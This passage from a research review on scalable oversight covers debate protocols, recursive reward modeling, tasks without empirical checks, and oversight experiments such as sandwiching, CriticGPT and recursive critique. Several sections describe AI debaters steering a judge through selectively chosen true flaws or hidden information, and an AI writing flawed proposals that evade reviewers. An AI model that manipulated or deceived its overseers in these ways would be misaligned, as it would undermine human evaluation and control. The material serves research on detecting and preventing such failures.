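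Earlier theoretical results looked more hopeful because they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to examine very little of a debate, but its result is limited by the same assumption. Obfuscated arguments are a problem even when the judge has plenty of time, because nobody can tell the judge where to look.

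### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims to examine further and can say that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge.

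Alice earns a reward if Bob's initial estimate for the main claim agrees with her answer. After that, she gains only by correctly identifying errors in his estimates. Each estimate is compared with his estimates for the smaller claims beneath it and, in the last round, with the human's judgement.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't exploit this, because whichever claim she picks is probably true and his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Bob can therefore doubt her conclusion without identifying the false claim.

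A dishonest Bob could abuse the same freedom. If a correct argument has 100 steps that must all hold, he can give each a 1% chance of being false. That may be enough to make the whole argument look false, yet each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing by correcting any of them. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that aren't too sensitive to small errors in the estimates for their steps.

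Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An argument with a smaller ρ is less sensitive to errors. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, so ρ is 4. For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100.

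Without stability, the method is less useful, but it still does not let false claims through. If Alice is right but has only a delicate argument, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable for fuzzy human judgements, since an argument that depends on dozens of imprecise claims all being exactly right deserves suspicion.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computation grows by a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. The factor is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs a suitable Bob by a procedure that needs the right answers, so it shows that he exists but not that training would find him. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three later co-authors found and fixed the error.

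*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, with a guarantee for every individual question. Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, and she loses if it is. Otherwise, he picks one of her smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure.

Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when most do not. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable are not, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. Over three levels of such claims, his chance is at least 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions raise the chance of catching her at least once to 99%. With 99 papers or smaller claims at each level, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. But if Alice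 says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error overturns the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. For mathematical proofs, where every step must hold, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker instead. Neither remedy covers long conceptual arguments in which every step matters and no program can check any of the steps. Such arguments are common in philosophy and strategy.

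A user may reach a correct verdict and still be misled about other questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly and can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose an assistant helps a city judge a rail plan and reports only true flaws, but always picks the ones that make rail look unreliable. The city may rightly reject this plan but be misled about the next one.

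Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version in which a debater shifts its probability estimates by too little to lose. The transcript can then carry information about a hidden question that the judge was never asked to consider, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not test whether such a transcript changes anyone's beliefs. But their result shows that rewarding correct verdicts does not control everything the assistant communicates, which matters when the same user later makes thousands of other judgements.

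### Wentworth and Leike on delegation

Wentworth argues more broadly that people are bad at evaluating work they delegate because they don't know what to look for. In his 2024 essay, he looks at the keyboard, carpet and refrigerator in his house. He expects that close research into almost any of them would reveal a flaw he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, companies have little incentive to remove them. An AI that learns from a user's approval would similarly have little incentive to remove flaws the user doesn't notice.

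He also describes a company where 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch. When the launch fails, the worker who made one of the connectors still doesn't know whether it was good, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project in itself. Similarly, a reader can check a research paper for made-up data or suspicious statistics, but one paper often doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is true.

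Wentworth's household examples show that evaluation is often poor, not that it is harder than production. However flawed his refrigerator is, he could hardly have built a better one. A commenter also reported the opposite experience, in which learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features that a buyer would never have thought of. But recursive reward modeling needs good evaluation. A refrigerator company might leave in faults by accident, whereas an agent training against a user's verdicts will exploit faults that the user misses.

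In his 2023 talk, Leike argued that judging an outcome is generally easier than producing it. His examples were that choosing a smartphone is much easier than building one, and that spectators of professional sport can tell who is playing well without being able to play that well themselves. He conceded exceptions in cryptography, where, for example, encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. But he thought that research, including AI alignment research, was easier to evaluate than to produce.

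His main reason was that if judging an idea were as hard as having it, scientists could not convince one another of anything and would each have to come up with the same ideas independently. This is a good argument that people can recognise many good ideas, but it is weaker evidence that they reliably reject bad ones, since a field can also spread a mistake. Most researchers also don't try thousands of variations to find one that gets past the reviewers.

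Wentworth made a related objection in the discussion of his first essay. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. The commenter answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. How high that chance must be depends on the damage a missed flaw could do, which could be much greater for a weakness in a power station's controls than for a plot hole in a novel.

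They also disagreed about whether people recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. The commenter asked for an example of a flaw that people can't recognise even then. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them, and suggested looking in a contest for obscure code. The commenter had already looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking but malicious code, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. The commenter also proposed looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if an expert says that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow the explanation, the expert can still show that the hole is real by breaking into the program.

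Leike shared some of the doubts. He said that an AI would have an incentive to write proposals that look good but contain flaws people would struggle to find, and that it is hard to know which tasks a given assistant can be trusted with. He guessed that human institutions do worse the more levels separate their work from anything people can judge directly. For example, he wasn't sure that anyone has a good way to work out which economic policies are good.

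## What it means for a task to lack an empirical ground

After a government cuts a tax, it can measure unemployment, but not what unemployment would have been without the cut. If the finance minister and a panel of advisers agree that the cut worked, they may be wrong and never see any evidence that contradicts them. That could still be true if an AI assistant gave them better statistics and stronger objections.

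### Ground truth and outside checks

The ground truth for an output is the correct verdict on it, known independently of the evaluators being trained or tested. People also use the phrase more loosely, for a correct answer that exists but nobody has. Leike uses it this way in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he says that the ground truth for the tasks he has in mind exists but is usually unavailable. In the strict sense, those tasks have no ground truth, even though they have a correct verdict.

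An outside check is a measurement, test, proof or known answer that can show a verdict to be wrong without relying on the evaluators in question. It can be much weaker than ground truth. For example, a crash shows that a judge model was wrong to approve a program, but a program that hasn't crashed may still contain a bug.

Whether something counts as an outside check depends on whose verdict it is checking. A cardiologist's diagnosis can be used to check the verdict of a medical student working with an AI assistant, but not the cardiologist's own. A second judge model trained on the same data as the first is a poor check on it, because the two probably make many of the same mistakes.

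The most familiar check is to observe an outcome by running the code, performing the experiment or waiting for the election. In mathematics, a formal proof serves the same purpose, since a proof checker can reject an argument that everyone in a seminar believed.

A known answer works when somebody better informed has already settled the question. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests two sources of known answers: work that experts can judge easily and laypeople can't, and research that people completed after the model's training data ends. Leike points out in his talk that expert answers eventually run out, because there is nobody left to hire who knows more.

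Developers can also deliberately add a flaw to a piece of work of unknown quality. However good the original was, the altered version is very likely worse, so an evaluator that prefers it is very likely mistaken. Leike calls these alterations "tampers" and warns that it is quite difficult to make them natural. An evaluator might catch every reversed minus sign but miss a badly designed experiment. It might also rank every pair correctly and still approve an original whose main conclusion is false.

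A task lacks an empirical ground, or is ungrounded, when no such check can test verdicts about it by the time somebody has to rely on them. In recursive reward modeling, that time is when the user's verdict becomes training data. Many tasks are only partly ungrounded. For instance, a program can check the arithmetic in a business plan, but not whether the plan is wise.

### Difficult, fuzzy, hard to supervise

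Leike distinguished "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks in a 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

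Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can say whether a picture shows one. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group, and think models do it well because people can give reliable feedback on it. They reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that the errors tend to be in the same direction.

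Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, without supporting evidence. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists misjudged whether the aether existed for decades, but the question had an empirical ground because an experiment could show that they were wrong.

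Predicting the shape of a protein, a long chain of small molecules that folds up, is difficult in yet another way. A biologist looking at two predicted shapes may have no idea which is right. But the task has excellent outside checks, because laboratories can measure the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. In a regular contest called CASP, teams predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public, and the organisers compare the predictions with the measurements.

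The reverse case is the question of whether Julius Caesar ever sneezed. The question is clear, and everyone would answer yes and almost certainly be right, but we are unlikely ever to find evidence that could overturn that answer. So an ungrounded verdict can be reliable. People trust this one because they have seen so many other people sneeze, and it is much less obvious what could justify similar trust in a judgement about an unprecedented AI system.

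The example also shows that the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks differs from the distinction between tasks with and without checks. Bowkis and colleagues define crisp tasks as those with clear criteria, verifiable success and expert agreement. The task about Caesar's sneeze has clear criteria and expert agreement, but success can't be verified.

Most evidence about what AI systems can do comes from tasks that are easy to check. *benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that many benchmark tasks let a model improve step by step against a score, so benchmarks tend to overestimate its ability on work without such a score. The post also reports anecdotally that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

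Research on oversight may have a similar problem. Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his group at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. The group's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, which left its techniques little to improve. If so, the fuzzy tasks that researchers can score are a poor sample of the ones they worry about.

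### How a check can be missing

Sometimes the outcome of a task comes too late to be useful for training. A company will eventually find out whether a strategy made money, but Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that such results are scarce and slow to arrive. If each strategy takes five years to produce a result, a policy trained on those results learns what worked in the market of five years ago.

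Observing a task's outcome can also be dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but patients may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to patients. Drug developers can work between these extremes by starting with a few volunteers and low doses.

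A fuzzy task can still have a fairly safe check later. Griffin's example is a document about company culture, which is hard to grade but might eventually affect profit. Similarly, nobody may know how to score an idea for making AI systems more capable, but a good one eventually improves benchmark results. Griffin claims only that the feedback isn't what makes this work dangerous, not that the work is safe. There may be no such check for whether a superintelligent system is safe, because developers can't release it, observe a catastrophe and then adjust its weights.

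The missing outcome may instead be counterfactual, as with the tax cut. Carlsmith observes that economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist. When they can run one, it tests a type of decision rather than an individual decision. A trial that gives a subsidy to 500 randomly chosen towns and withholds it from 500 others measures the average effect well, but doesn't show how a particular subsidized town would have fared without the money.

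Finally, experts may not share a standard. Two economists who agree on every effect of a tax can still disagree about whether it was a good idea, because one cares more about growth and the other about inequality, and more data would not settle their disagreement.

### A number, normal science, and thinking about it

Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate the work in them. In what he calls "number go up" domains, they use a crisp quantitative measure. His main example is how well a language model predicts internet text. Much research on making AI more capable has measures of this kind.

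In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. These questions are fuzzier, but Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, with clear progress and a lot of agreement among experts. He credits constant contact with phenomena that researchers can experiment on, and formal methods like those of mathematics, which he also counts as normal science. Fields seem weaker where these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and theoretical physicists struggle to resolve debates that produce no testable predictions.

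Carlsmith's last domain is "conceptual research", where people can only think and argue about the work, and nothing later reveals whether the view they reached was right. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He believes such fields have made progress, but he also sees widespread disagreement that is hard to resolve, which makes him wary of relying on human evaluation there.

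The label depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on the thinking that went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. The label can also apply to questions that have a factual answer. There will be a fact about what happens in 2050, but a reader who has to judge a forecast now cannot look it up.

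One objection is that conceptual claims often become testable later, as happened with recursive reward modeling. Carlsmith lists the 2018 paper as conceptual research because it appeared before anyone could test the method properly, and says it would have counted as empirical if experiments had been possible immediately. He also asks how much research that neither experiments nor formal methods could check went into building rockets and nuclear reactors. The answer is presumably very little, which suggests that untestable work may matter less than its defenders think.

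For Carlsmith, what counts is whether a test is available when someone needs the evaluation. This seems right for training, but it makes the problem a matter of degree, because a test that arrives next month can still correct a reward model if the mistakes made in the meantime are tolerable. Physicists could tolerate being wrong about the aether for decades, but not if the first real test had been a power station that would explode if the theory was false.

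### Judgement as evidence and judgement as the standard

Engineers can all agree that a bridge will carry a train and still be wrong. Their judgement is evidence about whether the bridge will hold, but it doesn't determine whether it will.

The standard for a novel, by contrast, is its readers' considered judgement. If they still love it after finishing it, thinking it over and arguing about it, no measurement could show that it was bad. Some philosophers believe that the quality of art does not depend on anyone's response to it, but a person who asks an AI system for a novel presumably wants one they will value.

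In his talk, Leike treats two kinds of question as problems with an unavailable ground truth. His examples of the first kind include whether a statement is true and whether an agent harmed a human during a long task, and a labeller can be plainly wrong about either. His example of the second is which of two replies is less offensive, which depends largely on how people would take the replies once they understood them.

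When judgement is the standard, the natural target for recursive reward modeling is the verdict the user would reach with enough time and information. A hasty verdict can differ from this, as when a reader admires the first chapter of a book but would find the whole book hollow. The assistant should help the user reach the considered verdict sooner, and developers can test whether it does by having users read some of the books in full. This target is close to the user's intentions, which Leike and colleagues said they wanted reward models to learn.

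The considered verdict that an assistant is meant to help a user reach is not fully defined, because the assistant can change the user's taste as well as inform it. Suppose readers who hear about a novel's faults first end up disliking it, and readers who hear about its merits first end up loving it, even though both groups read every page. Then there is no single considered verdict, because the verdict depends on which the assistant presents first.

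Where the user's judgement is evidence of a fact, their conclusion also has to be true. Developers can measure how often it is true if they have outside checks. Without those checks, recursive reward modeling can still aim for verdicts that survive every objection the assistants find, but developers have no direct way to tell how often such verdicts are true.

### Five cases

Considered judgement is the standard for a novel as a whole, though some aspects, such as the consistency of the plot, can be checked. Sales figures are an observed outcome, but they don't measure whether this user will value the book. Two readers can also disagree about the ending without either being mistaken, so a reward model has to learn a particular person's taste.

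An informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose, either establishes its conclusion or does not, so a mathematician's approval is only evidence that it does. The proof can be checked independently by translating it into a language that a proof checker can read. Carlsmith points out that formal methods can't show whether a formalisation captures the intended idea. For example, a proof checker will accept the theorem that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. A person still has to notice that the theorem is vacuous. This usually takes much less judgement than following the whole proof, which makes informal proof the most favourable of the five cases for recursive reward modeling.

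A forecast that solar power will supply most of the world's electricity in 2050 has a clear criterion and will one day have a known answer. Until then, people's judgement of the forecast provides some evidence, but nobody can check it directly. Even in 2050, one result will be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. If one person gave the event a 70% chance and another gave it 50%, and it happens, the result favours the first by only 7 to 5. A hundred independent questions would separate them well, since the first would expect about 70 of the events to happen and the second about 50, give or take five. But forecasts for 2050 are not independent, because a single war or invention could change the outcomes of dozens of them. Developers can train on questions that resolve within weeks, but they would have to assume that skill at those carries over to questions decades away.

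A philosophical argument can be partly formal. One argument holds that nobody is to blame for what they could not have avoided. If earlier causes fix everything people do, nobody could have avoided anything, so in such a world nobody is to blame. A program can confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the premises are true. Some philosophers reject the first premise with the case of a man who votes as he pleases, unaware that a device in his brain would have forced the same vote if he had wavered. An assistant could raise this case, but the user would still have to decide whether it refutes the premise.

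Philosophers also disagree about whether such a judgement is evidence of a moral fact or part of what sets the standard, so it isn't clear what the reward model should be learning. One modest target is the quality of philosophical work, because Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree fairly well on which work is excellent while disagreeing about the answers. A system trained on that agreement might learn to write arguments that philosophers respect, including arguments for opposite conclusions.

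An assessment of a more capable AI system combines several of these problems. The assessor's judgement is evidence about a fact, namely whether the system will behave well after release. The direct test, observing the system after release, comes late and may be unsafe, and experts disagree about how much the available tests show. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that the misaligned personas models have adopted so far have all been easy for people to verify as misaligned. Success at spotting these personas is weak evidence that assessors would spot faults in a system that hides them better.

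Leike describes one partial check, the automated audit, in which one AI agent tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge model evaluates the result. He calls this very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment available at the time. An audit can refute a claim that a system is safe if it catches the system doing something people recognise as harmful. A clean result is harder to interpret, because it depends on what the judge model can detect, and the audit does not independently check that model's verdicts.

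## Experiments with trained evaluators where answers are known

To test whether an AI assistant helps people judge answers more accurately, researchers choose tasks where participants can't judge the answers well alone, but the researchers can check them using an expert, an answer key or a program. If participants changed half of their verdicts after using the assistant and nobody knew the right ones, the experiment would show only that the assistant was persuasive.

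### Putting a model between novices and experts

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything they have written. The experts' only role is to check the result at the end.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with outdated studies and many uninformed social media posts. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical book. They have to decide for themselves when their method is reliable enough. Doctors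 then check whether they were right, and if they were wrong, the researchers try another method. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, so that people can later use it where no expert could check the results.

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried a simpler version with multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other group had five minutes per question to answer 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask anything they liked of a chatbot that had no special training for helping people judge.

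On the exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the chatbot, while the chatbot's best score by itself was 66%. On the stories, participants averaged 49% alone and 77% with the chatbot, and the chatbot's best score was 67%. Participants with the chatbot still scored below published estimates for experts, which were 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the stories.

The participants' notes suggest that the chatbot helped most when its claims were easy to confirm. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. For the stories, they asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked the passage up. It was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where one participant noticed that it tended to make things up.

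Participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked, which made the experiment easier than real oversight in one respect. This probably had little effect on the scores, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group who scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%), since the design requires people who lack something the model can supply.

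Even when the exam group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time. Without the answer key, nothing would have distinguished these wrong answers from the correct ones.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because models have since matched estimated expert performance on MMLU. The design is still useful, but researchers have to keep finding harder questions that someone can still answer.

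### Judging a summary without reading the book

OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the earliest attempt to train something like recursive reward modeling on a realistic task. The goal was a model that could summarise whole novels. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which made ordinary human feedback too expensive.

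A program split each book into about 200 short passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarised each group. This repeated until one summary was left, usually after four rounds. Labellers wrote summaries and compared the model's summaries at different levels. Their comparisons were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the summarising model.

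Wu and colleagues say that this counts as recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help a person judge the higher ones. In practice, the labellers judged each higher summary only against the summaries it was made from, not against the book. For instance, a character in *Pride and Prejudice* asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. If a higher summary had repeated this mistake, a labeller would have marked it as accurate.

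Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers check the book itself, with the lower-level summaries only as an aid. However, their models could process only about 1,500 words at a time, and checking the book would also have made the labellers' work harder.

The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent for it to have seen. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, as did some human summaries. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

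More important for recursion, training on the higher levels added little. A model trained only on each book's opening passages and the one summary combining them did about as well on whole books as models trained on every level. The last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this and did not rule out a bug. One possible cause was that labels at the higher levels were worse, because labellers agreed less often when working from less coherent summaries.

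The experiment showed that a model could learn from judgements about small pieces of a book and produce some good summaries of whole books, but not that assisted judgements at higher levels improved the model. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the procedure for this task.

### Critics and planted flaws

OpenAI next trained models to critique summaries by imitating critiques that people had written (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Each summary covered one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says that it should mention that the kingdom is in a video game.

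Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model that they could use, edit or ignore. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% when working alone, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

A labeller who accepts every complaint would also report more flaws, so these figures don't show that the labellers judged better. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid, and accepted about the same share of those made with help (71%) as of those made without (73%). Because labellers made more criticisms with help,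 they found more real flaws and also reported more false ones.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted flaws to train a critic as well as to test it. OpenAI paid programmers to insert a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe the bug as if they had caught it in review. The programmers had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic, CriticGPT, to score well on that model.

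In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only in the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check with a folder such as "/safedir-old", whose path begins the same way. Once told of this flaw, a programmer can confirm it in a minute. In the same review, CriticGPT exaggerated several smaller problems.

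With a planted bug, the programmers knew what a good critique had to mention. When they compared critiques of ordinary poor code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the disagreement led to a worse reward model. If so, the training worked partly because the flaws were known, and it may work less well for tasks where nobody can plant a flaw that is both realistic and certain.

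The trained critic caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers whom OpenAI employed to train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They wrote fewer comments than the critic and sometimes did not know the software library involved. Planted bugs are harder to spot than typical ones, so McAleese and colleagues also used mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already noticed. Raters who did not know who had written each review preferred the critic's reviews of these mistakes to a human's 63% of the time.

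### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to say why, which leaves the user with nothing to check. An honest debater has the same problem when they know that an argument contains a false step but can't find it.

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure the difference by having a model write two answers to a question and choosing one of them in three ways:

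- At random, which measures how well the model produces answers.
- By the model's own estimate of which answer is less likely to contain a flaw, which measures how well it recognises flaws.
- By having the model criticise both answers and a person judge how serious each criticism is, which measures how well it explains flaws.

If choosing by recognition gives better answers than choosing by critique, the model has some knowledge of quality that doesn't appear in its critiques. The differences can't be large, because even a perfect choice between two answers would score only 75% against a random pick from the same pair. Half of the time the random pick is the same answer, which counts as a tie.

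On summaries, recognition did better than critique, by about the same margin for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues also used four artificial tasks for which a program could check whether answers and critiques were correct. Among these tasks, recognition did better on logic puzzles, while critique did better on addition and reading comprehension.

"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" suggests that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. The evidence is suggestive, but a model can also recognize a poor summary from clues other than its flaws. For example, it might identify a labeller by writing style and guess that this person's summaries are usually poor.

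McAleese and colleagues found another problem with the measure. They trained separate models to say whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. A model's ability to recognise flaws is therefore not an upper limit on the flaws it can explain, at least when measured this way.

### Invented faults

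Critics also report faults that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain an invented one. They could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques of each answer and choosing among them using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus gave longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more. They did not know which balance would be best for training, because testing each setting would have required its own round of data collection and training.

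People who worked with the critic helped mainly by deleting some of the faults it had invented. In this team condition, reviewers started with the critic's comments already in the form. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often added one of their own. Their reviews covered far more of the serious problems than those of people working alone, but no more than the critic's own reviews. They contained fewer invented faults than the critic's reviews, but more than those of unaided people. Raters preferred the team's review to an unaided person's 60% of the time, and preferred the critic's review to an unaided person's 63% of the time.

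OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had already marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% had their rating lowered that much. The two percentages describe different samples, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed a false critique. The critic was clearly useful for finding answers worth a second look, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the critiques improved reviewers' accuracy.

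McAleese and colleagues also tested directly whether the critic made evaluators more accurate. They used competition programming problems with test suites, which show whether a solution works. Programmers saw one solution that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had to sample a great many attempts to find working solutions to problems this hard, whereas the critic wrote only one critique per solution. They used an early critic, so a better one with more computing time might do well.

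This small negative result in an appendix deserves more attention than it usually gets because it measured whether people reached the right verdict, which is what recursive reward modeling trains on. The favourable results measured the critiques. McAleese and colleagues assume that better critiques lead to better labels and better policies, but they did not train a code-writing model on the assisted labels. They call their method "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and say they don't know whether critique can be used effectively for it.

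### Critiques of critiques

Saunders and colleagues had suggested training critics of critics as a next step. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They did not train any models. Most of them worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the social media company Xiaohongshu.

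Researchers recruited 32 graduates and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. At the first stage, one person answered a question and explained why. At the second, another person read two such answers, criticised them, and answered the question. At the third, someone else read two of these critiques along with the original answers, criticised the critiques, and answered the question. Only the researchers used the answer key.

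A reading question about traditional crafts shows why this could become easier. The task was to find the option that did not reflect the value of passing on traditional skills. One person pointed out that the passage mentions pots for food and daily life, while option B mentions pots for medicine, so everyone who came later only had to compare two phrases.

Accuracy rose at each stage in all five exams. In mathematics it went from 66% for single answers to 82% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But a critique of critiques uses the work of five people, and five people can also just vote. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the stages with majority votes that took about the same effort:

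| Exam (accuracy in %) | One answer | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Extra effort explains most of the gain. A simple vote among five answers achieves 57% to 89% of the improvement that a critique of critiques makes over a single answer, depending on the exam. Comparing the last two columns is the fairest test of the second level. The largest difference is four percentage points in mathematics, or fewer than three questions out of 64, and there is no difference in Chinese reading. The critique of critiques was never worse than a vote, so it may well have a small advantage, but these numbers are too small to establish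 one.

Wen and colleagues added a third level for English and mathematics. Accuracy rose again, to 67% in English and 94% in mathematics, compared with 63% and 91% for the best vote with the same effort. These differences amount to two or three questions.

The more relevant experiment for recursive reward modeling is the one in which AI models wrote the answers and critiques and people judged only the last stage. It used harder mathematics and English questions, on which two versions of the Qwen model did better than the participants. People's accuracy was 34% to 44% when they worked alone and 53% to 69% when they judged the models' answers. In every case, they were more accurate than the answers they judged. People can therefore supervise a model that outperforms them, at least on exam questions.

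Adding levels helped less consistently. Judging the model's critiques instead of its answers raised human accuracy by 2 to 8 points in three of the four combinations of exam and model, and lowered it by 3 points in the other. The third level lowered accuracy in three of the four. On the English exam with the smaller model, accuracy fell from 67% to 64% while people's confidence rose slightly, so anyone without the answer key would have had no reason to stop at the second level.

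Finally, Wen and colleagues had models do every stage. In most cases, the critiques did little or no better than the original answers. When one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached the right answer 56% of the time, and a Gemma model with 9 billion reached it 42% of the time. These models were small and had not been trained for the task, so the results are little evidence of what current models could do after training.

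### Training a second evaluator

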